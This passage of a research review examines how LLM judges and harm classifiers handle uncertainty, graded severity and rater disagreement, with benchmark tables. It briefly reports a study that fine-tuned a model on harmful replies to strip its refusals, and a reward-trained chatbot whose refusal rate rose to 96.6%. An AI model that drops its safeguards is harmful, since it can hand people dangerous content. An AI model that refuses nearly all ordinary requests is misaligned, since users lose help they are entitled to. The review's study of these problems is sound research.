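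Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured how completely a verdict can restate the reasoning before it. LLM judges checked factual claims against evidence and could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. They had to write their reasoning before the verdict. In 279 responses from one model, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998. On 57 claims, the model chose a side although the correct label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among its 20 most probable next words.

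A judge may have detected the conflict despite the low probability. Xu asked judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The test was too unreliable to interpret for the other two models.

Xu also had the judges list the evidence on each side before ruling. The table covers claims whose correct label was "conflicting":

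| Judge | One-sided verdicts, standard prompt | One-sided verdicts after listing evidence | Of those, judge had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Listing the evidence reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges, so the form of the reasoning matters. Part of the improvement came from judges answering "conflicting" more often, even for some claims with one-sided evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the two judges best at recognizing conflicting evidence, had written down the opposing evidence in about two thirds of their remaining errors. A harm judge could likewise describe the provocation accurately and then ignore it in its verdict.

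A judge's written reasoning can be a better guide to whether its verdict is correct than the probability of the answer word. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) scored judges' reasoning on features such as whether the intermediate checks agreed with the verdict. It then measured how often a correct verdict received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, where chance gives 0.5. For three Qwen3.5 models, the probability of the answer word scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so it tended to be higher on errors. The features of the reasoning scored between 0.56 and 0.70.

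Another way to recover the missing uncertainty is to have the model reason about the same case several times. This recovered little for the classifiers in Na's two studies. In the text study, the majority verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. In the image study, two independent runs of reasoning led to different verdicts on 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. If a model splits 60–40 on a case, two runs disagree 48% of the time, so no more than about 5% of the text cases could have been split that evenly. The overall probabilities for this classifier were therefore probably almost as polarised as the single scores, at least at the moderate level of randomness that Na used.

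Na interprets the stable verdicts as a sign that the model reaches a verdict before reasoning and then justifies it. Stability alone doesn't establish this, since a person who works out 17 × 23 five times should get the same answer each time, even though the answer depends on the working.

Na's other evidence comes from a simple probe that estimated the verdict from the model's internal state. The estimated confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. If that figure is an average over many cases, it could hide large movements in opposite directions. For example, three cases that all start at 0.67 and finish at 1, 1 and 0 still average 0.67. Llama-3-8B corrected 705 false alarms, which shows that reasoning often changes the verdict in at least one model.

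### Narrower ratings

The same narrowing appears when LLM judges rate quality on a scale. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges rate chatbot replies from 1 to 9, with or without writing a brief explanation first (chain-of-thought), and recorded the probability of every possible rating, not just the rating the judge would write.

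For a typical reply, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities over the ratings was about 0.8 points without an explanation and about 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. The spread was narrower with an explanation in all 12 reported combinations of model, question format and benchmark.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the judge gave a higher rating to the reply that people preferred. They compared two ways of turning the probabilities into one rating, taking the most probable rating or taking the average weighted by probability:

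| Judge and method | Correct with explanation | Correct without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most probable rating | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, average | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most probable rating | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 72.7% | 79.3% |

Across four judges and several formats, the average rating was more accurate than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of its advantage came from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B gave no explanation, its most probable rating was the same for both replies in 35% of pairs, and averaging identified the right reply in 69% of those.

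Using the average, judges that scored replies did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. On the safety questions, dropping the explanation when scoring one reply at a time raised Llama-3.1-8B from 73.0% to 80.8% and Prometheus-2-7B from 65.7% to 76.6%, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Mistral-7B. Smaller models often did worse without an explanation when they chose directly between two replies, and on one benchmark Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

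The study used one explanation and one prompt design for each rating, so the narrower spread doesn't include variation among the explanations a judge might have written. The results also concern which of two replies is better, so they don't directly test mixed harm cases.

An average would help with some of those cases, such as the harassment reply, where the average is close to "warn" even though "block" is the most common answer. But an average can't distinguish agreement on "warn" from an even split between "allow" and "block", so an operator who wants to detect disagreement needs the probability of each answer.

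### Predicting how people will divide

A judge could also use its reasoning to estimate how many people would object to a text. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 setups. The tests used models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and five datasets, covering hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot replies. Ordinary chat models answered directly in one condition and after chain-of-thought reasoning in another. The third condition used the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose long reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

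For each dataset, the researchers picked 200 items on which a third to a half of the raters were in the minority. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's predicted share of raters and the actual share. The prompts for these results contained no worked examples.

| Dataset | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | DeepSeek-R1 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
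| Chatbot preferences | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, chain-of-thought did best on all five datasets, and the DeepSeek-R1 family did better than direct answers on four. With five worked examples, the DeepSeek-R1 family did worse than direct answers on four of the five, and chain-of-thought kept a clear lead only on hate speech. Across setups with and without examples, chain-of-thought beat direct answers in 70% of comparisons on these divided items. The DeepSeek-R1 family beat the ordinary chat models in only 18%. The evidence that DeepSeek-R1's kind of reasoning is worse than chain-of-thought is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse than no reasoning.

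None of these averages is impressive, because a model that always predicted an even split would be off by at most 16.7 points on items chosen this way. That strategy would fail on ordinary items, where most raters agree. On those items, the results for the DeepSeek-R1 family were mixed. Its predicted shares were closer to the real ones in 62% of comparisons, but it was no better at identifying which items would divide raters. Making the models reason for longer rarely helped.

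How the researchers asked for the split between raters mattered more than the type of reasoning. In 98.3% of comparisons on the divided items, models estimated the split better when asked to state it as a percentage than when the researchers sampled ten answers and counted them. Sampling was better for predicting the majority label. An operator who polls a judge repeatedly may therefore get a more reliable verdict but a worse estimate of how much raters disagree.

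Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single checkable answer makes models less able to represent several defensible ones. A reward for matching one label can favour near-certainty, which fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Also, only the largest of the five DeepSeek-R1 models was trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four learned by imitating its reasoning.

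The researchers also read the reasoning behind 40 predictions on which the largest DeepSeek-R1 model and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's text focused on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's text discussed raters with different backgrounds. That assumption makes sense when a platform wants its written policy applied consistently, but it is a mistake when the developer wants to know how many people would disagree.

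## Harm classifiers built with more than two levels

Some developers train harm classifiers that can output a middle label or a severity score. The middle can mean moderate severity, disagreement or an open policy question, depending on the classifier.

### Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, a family of harm classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels prompts and chatbot replies "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "Controversial" as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or be judged differently across applications. The report calls the three labels severity levels, but this definition is about policy. A mild insult would be "Safe" if every platform tolerates it, and a serious one would be "Controversial" if some platforms allow it.

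Few texts in the training data had the middle label, so the team used disagreements between models to assign it. They split the 1.19 million examples into two halves. They trained two classifiers on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and had both label the second half. If the two disagreed on a text, the team labeled it "Controversial". They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

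The report contradicts itself about which classifier was stricter. It says that doubling the safe examples makes a classifier more permissive, as one would expect, but then gives the name "Strict" to the classifier with extra safe examples and says it tends to answer "Unsafe". The two names are probably swapped. A swap wouldn't change which texts get the middle label, because that label depends only on whether the classifiers disagree.

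This procedure finds texts near the boundary that a model learned from one set of labels. It does not use any platform's policy, so real platforms may or may not disagree about those texts.

An operator can count "Controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of the largest model on five sets of user prompts:

| Prompts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
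|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Strict mode works better on Aegis, as expected if evaluators count that dataset's "Needs Caution" label as unsafe. On chatbot replies, the two modes scored within two points of each other on six of seven test sets. The Qwen team suspects that datasets differ more on prompts than on replies because some allow risky prompts, on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others block them.

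The team also trained a mid-sized version without the middle label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, while the same model with the label scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode. The label therefore helps an operator who knows which mode fits the platform. The largest model's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an earlier classifier, PolyGuard.

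All of these test sets have two labels, so someone has to convert the middle label, "Controversial", into one of the others before scoring. The scores therefore can't measure how often "Controversial" is the right answer.

### BingoGuard's severity levels

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades how harmful a chatbot's reply is from 0 (safe) to 4, with a separate rubric for each of 11 topics, such as weapons, self-harm and invasion of privacy. If a user asks how to build a bomb, a refusal is harmless, and a reply that discusses bombings and condemns them is slightly harmful. A reply that gives detailed instructions, encouragement and links to suppliers belongs at the top of the scale.

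The rubrics draw on seven dimensions, including whether a reply is educational or malicious, whether it warns against the harm or supports it, and whether it affects one person or a whole group. An educational purpose or a warning lowers the harm level, much as a mitigating circumstance would. None of the seven covers provocation or accident, which matter more in disputes between people than in a chatbot's replies.

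Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful replies, let alone replies of a chosen severity, so Yin and colleagues had to manufacture their data:

1. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 300 harmful replies, which was enough to make it answer harmful requests.
2. Several chatbots rewrote its answers at each of the four harmful levels.
3. Human annotators kept the rewrites that fitted the rubric, between 273 and 502 per level.
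4. The researchers fine-tuned separate generators for each level on part of this set, and used them to write replies in bulk.

In the training data, a reply's severity label records which generator wrote it. Nobody checked these labels by hand.

Yin and colleagues then made the safe-or-unsafe part of the training data harder. They trained a preliminary classifier and swapped in harmful replies that it had classified as safe. If two other classifiers also classified a reply as safe, the researchers undid the swap, since the reply might really have been harmless. This removes some labelling errors, but also harmful replies that all three classifiers miss. They left level 1 replies out of this part of the data. Including them had lowered scores on other benchmarks, perhaps because such replies count as safe under other policies.

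The test set has 988 replies with severity labels that people had checked. On a sample of 200, agreement between annotators was moderate, with an alpha of 0.67. BingoGuard answered two separate questions about the test replies:

| Severity level | Replies it called unsafe | F1 for naming the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 73.0 |
| 2 | 75.2% | 78.5 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 81.5 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 80.9 |

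BingoGuard is fairly good at identifying level 1 replies, yet it labels 81% of them safe when the only options are safe and unsafe. Both answers are consistent with its training. An operator who requests the severity level only after an "unsafe" verdict will therefore leave most mild cases ungraded. At naming the level, BingoGuard averaged 78.4, while GPT-4o, a general model given five examples in its prompt, averaged 54.3.

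The probability of "unsafe" didn't reliably indicate severity. It averaged more than 0.9 at every level, both for BingoGuard and for Llama Guard 3, Meta's two-way classifier. (These averages must leave out replies that the models called safe, because otherwise BingoGuard's average at level 1 couldn't exceed about 0.6.) The test set had several replies to each of 279 requests, and for 80 of those requests BingoGuard's probabilities didn't follow the order of severity. Raising the threshold for "unsafe" therefore wouldn't reliably let the mildest replies through. Yin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training objective, which fits the words "safe" and "unsafe" without any information about severity.

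The grading task had little effect on detecting harm in Yin and colleagues' comparison, although they credit severity levels with a significant gain. Without the task, detection fell by 0.3 points on their test set and rose by 0.4 on public ones. The harder replies from the filter helped more, adding about three points on their test set and two on public ones. The two-way task helped grading more than grading helped detection, since learning both tasks raised the average score for naming the level from 69.3 to 78.4.

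### FlexBench and changing policies

A platform can tighten or relax its rules overnight, while retraining a classifier takes longer. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built a benchmark called FlexBench to test how classifiers cope. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot replies from public datasets, sorted into five tiers of severity. Half are benign, and each of the other tiers makes up an eighth. Three policies draw the line in different places:

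| Policy | Tiers that count as unsafe | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | low, moderate, high, extreme | 50% |
| Moderate | moderate, high, extreme | 37.5% |
| Loose | high, extreme | 25% |

For existing classifiers, Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each policy on a small validation set. GPT-5 instead received the policy in its prompt. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

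| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard's score falls 16 points from the strict policy to the loose one, which Ding and colleagues report as a relative drop of 19.2%. They take such drops as evidence that two-way classifiers are brittle.

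Much of the drop could come from the F1 score itself, which falls when harmful items become rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones under every policy. If the strict policy gives 1,000 items of each kind, the classifier catches 800 unsafe items and raises 200 false alarms, for an F1 of 80. If the loose policy gives 500 unsafe items and 1,500 safe ones, it catches 400 and raises 300 false alarms, for an F1 of 67. The score falls 13 points even though the classifier is no worse at telling safe items from unsafe ones. FlexGuard's F1 fell only about six points under the same change, so it seems to be better at separating the upper tiers.

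Tuning also went wrong for some classifiers. A classifier that flags every item scores 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one, and some tuned classifiers got exactly those scores. WildGuard, for example, scored 54.55 on replies under the moderate policy with its tuned threshold, but 77.54 with its ordinary answers. A looser policy doesn't always lower the score. Qwen3Guard's lowest score on replies was under the strict policy (69.2) and its highest was under the moderate one (81.2).

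### How FlexGuard learned its scores

FlexGuard gives each text a harm category and a score from 0 to 100, which is meant to reflect severity rather than probability. An operator sets the threshold, which defaults to 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one.

Its training texts came from two public datasets whose labels say only safe or unsafe. To get graded targets, Ding and colleagues had an LLM judge, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score every text against a rubric. They then adjusted each score to fit the original label:

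- if the original label is safe, target = 0.4 × judge's score
- if the original label is unsafe, target = 40 + 0.6 × judge's score

When the judge gives a 50, the target becomes 20 or 70, depending on the old label. This brings part of the two-way verdict back into the graded scale, but it also slightly increased agreement between the judge and human annotators, from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on replies.

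FlexGuard first learned to imitate the judge's reasoning and the adjusted scores. Reinforcement learning followed, with one point for the right category, minus one for a wrong category, and this reward for the score:

score reward = 2 − 4 × |score − target| ÷ largest possible error

An error of a given size loses the most credit in the middle of the scale, where the largest possible error is smallest. A score that misses by 25 earns nothing when the target is 50 and the largest possible error is 50, but it earns 0.89 when both are 90.

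Two variants suggest that a model needs graded labels to learn a useful grade. In one, Ding and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with random numbers, mostly low for safe texts and mostly high for unsafe ones. The model's average F1 on prompts was 64.6, compared with 64.3 for a model trained on the two-way labels, so a continuous output alone added almost nothing. In the other, they rewarded only the category during reinforcement learning, and the average was 69.7, compared with 77.9 after the imitation stage alone and 81.8 with the full method.

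Under the rubric, the judge lists any mitigating factors, but the formula for scoring prompts has no term for them. The formula starts from a base score for the tier, adds points for risk factors, clear intent and the share of the text that concerns the harm, and subtracts points for ambiguous wording. A mitigating factor can therefore lower the score only by making the wording more ambiguous, making the intent less clear or moving the text to a different tier.

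### Five levels from three classifiers

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the middle of the scale yet another meaning. They built a dataset of 1.5 million examples that combine images with users' requests and chatbots' replies. Three existing classifiers judged each request and reply. Qwen3Guard has three possible answers, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 have two each, so their answers can combine in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways.

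Wang and colleagues ran the classifiers on two older datasets with safe-or-unsafe labels and recorded how often each combination went with an "unsafe" label. They then grouped the combinations into five levels:

| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Replies labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core (all three agree) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
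| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all three agree) | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The levels therefore measure probability rather than severity, and a petty insult that all three classifiers flag belongs to the top level.

Some of the disagreement comes from missing information. Qwen3Guard takes only text as input, so it would have to classify the request "How do I use this?" without the picture, which could show a corkscrew or a pistol. Its "Controversial" answer already marks a disagreement between two earlier models. For images without text, Wang and colleagues instead discarded every case on which their two labelling models disagreed. Classifiers can also be uncertain about cases that people find clear, as the AIMS prompts showed.

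They used these levels to train classifiers called SafeAtlas Guard, and spread each label over neighbouring levels to discourage false certainty. A case at the middle level gets a target of about 0.53 for that level, 0.22 for each neighbour and 0.015 for each end. Every case at the same level gets the same spread, however its three classifiers voted, so the targets resemble soft labels but don't reflect how the votes split on each case.

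The trained model computes a single number for each case and compares it with four cut-offs that are the same for all cases. That number determines the probabilities of the five levels and a risk score from 0 to 100. Two cases with the same risk score therefore have the same five probabilities, so the model cannot show that one is moderately harmful and the other is either very harmful or harmless.

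On 5,000 held-out cases, the largest model chose the right level 71.5% of the time and came within one level 96.6% of the time. Always choosing the middle level would come within one level 60% of the time. But Wang and colleagues made the labels for these cases by the same procedure as the training labels, so the figures mostly measure how well the model predicts the labels this procedure produces.

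Five people also assigned levels to each of 600 other cases. The model matched the most common human answer on 59.8% of them, while the original labels did so on only 52.5%. The model had apparently avoided learning some of the errors in its training labels. In a separate comparison of pairs, people agreed with the model about which case was riskier 96.6% of the time when the scores were at least 50 points apart. When the gap was under five points, they agreed 34.4% of the time and often considered the two cases equally risky.

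Training on all five levels instead of only the two extremes raised the average F1 on outside benchmarks from about 68 to 78. The two-level version also excluded every disputed example, so the gain may come partly from training on difficult cases rather than from the graded labels.

### One score under three policies

Microsoft's commercial filters for AI applications also rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. The levels make some allowance for context, so violence in fiction can count as low and educational uses of violent terms can count as safe. The definitions are harder to apply to the reply to a harasser, because they list insults under medium but give "I hate you! You are so stupid." as the example of low severity.

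The operator picks the lowest level for the filter to flag. In its table, Microsoft describes the "Low" setting as the least restrictive, although that setting flags the most content. For text models from its catalogue, Microsoft filters at medium and above by default.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores for each kind of harm, one for the probability that a reply is harmful and one for its severity. The filter sorts each score into negligible, low, medium or high. In one example from the documentation, the developer tells a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The reply's harassment scores are 0.716 for probability and 0.308 for severity, both of which count as medium. Google's three blocking policies treat it as follows:

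| Policy | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block low and above | either score is low, medium or high | blocked |
| Block medium and above | either score is medium or high | blocked |
| Block only high | either score is high | allowed |

Each policy reduces the two scores and their levels to a single yes or no. When the filter blocks a reply, the user gets no text, whether the reply was a rude joke or a serious threat.

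Because either score can trigger a block, all three policies block a reply that is very probably harassment, even if it is very mild. Adding the severity score can therefore only lead to more blocking. Operators can also use the probability alone, and Google's guide to another version of the Gemini interface describes filters that work only that way. Such a filter could let through a reply with a low probability of a very serious harm.

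These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Google also offers some customers a setting that blocks nothing and returns the scores, so they can write their own rules. Those customers could attach a warning to medium scores, which the three standard policies don't allow.

### Does a middle label only postpone the decision?

A sceptic could object that someone still has to treat every "Controversial" text as either safe or unsafe, as Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes do. If an operator always uses the same mode, the middle label adds little to what a two-way classifier could do.

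Postponing the decision is useful if the person who makes it later knows more. A platform knows its own policy, which the developer of a general classifier doesn't know. The gain of about ten points on ToxicChat over the version of Qwen3Guard without a middle label shows how much that knowledge can help.

On FlexBench, adjusting the threshold of a two-way classifier mostly didn't offer the same freedom as using more levels. On prompts, WildGuard did slightly worse with tuned thresholds than with its ordinary answers, which ignored the policy and scored 79.0, 74.8 and 60.0. A threshold can separate moderate harm from severe harm only if the classifier already scores them differently. Because the tuning failed so badly in other cases, a better procedure might still improve these classifiers' results.

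The objection doesn't apply when the middle level has its own action. The rubric for FlexGuard's LLM judge recommends a normal answer for prompts that score up to 40 and an answer with a warning for those from 41 to 60. From 61 to 80 it recommends a refusal with a lawful alternative, and above 80, a plain refusal. Answering with a warning is a decision that nobody has to revisit. But FlexBench scores only the split between safe and unsafe, so its results can't show whether the warnings would go to the right prompts.

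When the middle action is human review, the objection becomes cost. Ding and colleagues recommend human oversight of borderline cases, and their own annotators checked about 90 items an hour with suggestions from an LLM. If a platform handled a million messages a day and 5% fell in the middle, reviewers would need about 560 hours a day, or roughly 70 full-time people. A platform that can't pay for this will allow or block the whole middle group.

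A classifier's middle level can also be lost when another program uses its verdict. The Qwen team trained a chatbot with a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled the chatbot's reasoning and reply "Safe" and 0 otherwise, so "Controversial" replies received the same reward as "Unsafe" ones. In the mode without extended reasoning, the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, probably mainly because the reward did not encourage helpfulness. A second reward that also encouraged helpfulness and penalised refusals brought the rate down to 5.3%.

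### What developers' own benchmarks can show

A developer's benchmark can show that a classifier has learned the developer's scale. BingoGuard identifies its own severity levels far more accurately than GPT-4o does, and SafeAtlas Guard is rarely off by more than one level on its own scale. Neither result was guaranteed, since a model could have never used the middle levels.

The FlexBench results are weaker evidence that one classifier is better than another. FlexGuard learned from a rubric with the same tiers as FlexBench, while its competitors learned other scales. An LLM also suggested the FlexBench labels before people corrected them, which may have shifted the final labels towards how an LLM would grade. FlexGuard's lead nearly disappears on public benchmarks with two-way labels, where it averaged 84.0 on prompts and 88.3 on replies, compared with 84.4 and 87.2 for BingoGuard. But those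 benchmarks are a poor test of a graded score because each has only one boundary.

Even that boundary varies by benchmark. Wang and colleagues converted SafeAtlas Guard's risk score into a yes or no using thresholds that ranged from 20 on several benchmarks to 65 on OpenAI's moderation data. A text with a score of 50 would count as unsafe on ten of their eleven outside benchmarks and safe on the other. Where a benchmark had a validation set, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on that set, so the published results apply to an operator who already has labelled examples of the platform's policy.

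Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's largest model scored 70.5 on chatbot replies from the SafeRLHF dataset in the Qwen team's tests and 69.9 in tests by Wang and colleagues. Ding and colleagues report 91.1 for the same model and mode on a dataset of the same name, probably because they selected or prepared the replies differently.

None of these benchmarks isolates a mitigating circumstance. The Qwen team trained its classifier on pairs of similar prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that it wouldn't react to the word "make". But the prompts in such a pair differ in what the user wants to make, and neither includes a mitigating circumstance.

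The benchmarks also don't show whether people disagree about the cases that classifiers put in the middle. Wang and colleagues had five people grade each of their 600 cases, but they compared the model only with the most common answer. Their results therefore can't show whether the five disagreed more over cases at the "boundary uncertain" level than over the rest.

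## Tests of training and calibration methods that keep the middle

With a dataset that keeps every rater's vote, researchers can check whether a model's middle scores match real disagreement. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) used one to compare two remedies for a model trained on majority labels: adjusting the model's probabilities after training, and training a new model on the votes.

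### Five votes on each comment

The dataset contains 106,618 Instagram comments from 2013 to 2015. Five crowd workers rated each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe, using a rubric with an example of each level. Bisharat and colleagues kept the comments that at least three workers considered cyberbullying, then dropped 1,757 on which severity levels tied for the most votes. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of the remaining 9,553 comments. Krippendorff's alpha for the three severity levels was 0.19.

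These choices leave out part of the middle. The dropped comments are among the most evenly divided, and votes for "not cyberbullying" don't count towards the shares. If three workers chose "mild" and two chose "not cyberbullying", the target is 100% "mild".

The researchers trained one model on majority labels and an otherwise identical model on the share of raters who chose each label. Both models received each comment with the five comments before it. The Brier scores here compare a model's three probabilities with the raters' shares, so a perfect match scores 0.

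| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| The same model with temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| The same model with a map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| The same model with a map fitted to raters' shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Model trained on raters' shares, with the same kind of map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

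The noise floor exists because five votes are a small sample. If 60% of all potential raters would choose "mild", a panel of five will often produce two or four "mild" votes instead of three, so even a model that predicted the true 60% would miss. A model that has only the text may never get as low as 0.069, so Bisharat and colleagues trust the order of the steps more than the percentages.

### How the adjustments work

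Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number, T, before the software turns them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the harassment reply 0.01 for "allow", 0.01 for "warn" and 0.98 for "block". With T = 2, taking the square root of each probability gives about 0.1, 0.1 and 0.99. Dividing these by their total, 1.19, gives about 0.08, 0.08 and 0.83.

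The ten raters gave "block" only 40%, and the model would need a T of about 16 to match them. But the developer has to use the same T for every case. At T = 16, the model's "block" score for a death threat would drop from 0.998 to 0.43. Developers therefore choose the T that gives the lowest log penalty over a set of labelled examples, which is a compromise between clear and contested cases.

Temperature scaling never changes which verdict is the most probable, so a system that reports only the top label will use "warn" as rarely as before. A two-way classifier also still ranks the cases in the same order, so recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't change.

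The map in the later steps multiplies the logarithms of the three probabilities by a three-by-three matrix and adds a constant to each result. With twelve numbers to fit, it is more flexible and can learn regular patterns in the votes. For example, when most raters chose "mild", 96% of the dissenting votes were for "moderate" and almost none for "severe".

Most of the improvement comes from removing false certainty from the predictions in general, and only a little from telling contested comments apart from clear ones. Bisharat and colleagues checked this by replacing each prediction with the average split for its predicted label, so that every comment the model called "mild" got the same three shares. This scored 0.154, slightly worse than the map's 0.144.

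Soft-label training on its own scored 0.155, slightly worse than the majority-trained model with the map. Even a fixed rule that ignored how the votes split did fairly well, scoring 0.167 before any map. It gave every majority-"mild" comment the same target of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and used similar targets for the other levels.

Training on the votes still improves predictions. When the researchers hid one vote per comment, the soft-label model predicted it better in all ten rounds of testing. For a platform with an existing classifier, though, fitting the map takes much less work than retraining. The map also needs little data, since one fitted to a single rater's vote per comment scored 0.146, the same as one fitted to all five votes in that comparison.

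### Where the gains stop

Several models used ordinal losses, which take the order of the levels into account during training, but none scored higher than an ordinary three-way classifier. The ordinary classifier had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three levels) of 0.682, compared with 0.674 for CORN, 0.665 for EMD and 0.591 for CORAL. All the models used the same untuned settings, which may have put some of the ordinal methods at a disadvantage.

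Accuracy was also a poor guide to how closely a model agreed with the raters. Before any adjustment, the two matched models had macro-F1 scores of 0.685 and 0.696, but their Brier scores were 0.294 and 0.155. A developer comparing only accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer the second model.

The soft-label models did worst on the comments that raters found clearest, with Brier scores between 0.32 and 0.34 on unanimous comments and between 0.06 and 0.07 on comments that split three to two. A model that assigns a probability of 0.55 to the correct level and 0.35 to the level next to it would score about 0.34 on a unanimous comment. Training meant to reduce false certainty can therefore create some central tendency. Soft-label training also didn't help on the 487 comments with a "severe" majority, where the majority-trained model with the map was slightly better.

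Bisharat and colleagues repeated the steps on EPIC, a set of texts that raters labelled as ironic or not, and on ConvAbuse, a set of conversations rated on five levels of abuse. The table shows the share of the possible improvement achieved after each step.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Map fitted to raters' shares | Soft-label training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
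| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Temperature scaling provided most of the improvement on all three datasets, and soft-label training added a little. The more flexible calibration map helped only on the Instagram comments and did slightly worse than temperature scaling on ConvAbuse.

EPIC also records the raters' gender, and the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of its items. Soft-label training matched both groups better than the adjusted majority model did, but it was still less accurate for women than for men, and that gap didn't shrink. A model that gives one set of shares per item can't show that two groups see the item differently.

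The map also helped two LLM judges that had received only the rubric. It lowered Qwen3.6-27B's Brier score from 0.342 to 0.149. GPT-4o-mini, whose average confidence had been 0.96, had a Brier score of 0.160 afterward.

None of this made the models good at spotting contested comments. The soft-label model's uncertainty ranked a contested comment above a clear one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the map didn't improve this. Moderators who saw the predicted shares would therefore have a fairly accurate idea of how raters usually divide, but little warning that a particular comment is unusually divisive.

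Confidence was more useful for choosing which comments people should review. When people reviewed the 30% of comments the model was least confident about, its labels on the rest matched the majority 77.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% when the 30% were chosen by the raters' actual disagreement. Bisharat and colleagues recommend selecting comments by confidence and showing reviewers the predicted shares, but they haven't tested whether seeing the shares improves decisions.

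### Calibration of existing harm classifiers

Most tests of deployed harm classifiers have only one correct label per text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined nine classifiers on twelve benchmarks. On a test set from WildGuardMix, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were at least 90% confident in most of their predictions. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbot replies, at 11.4%. High accuracy didn't guarantee good calibration. On prompts written to trick chatbots into unsafe answers, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%.

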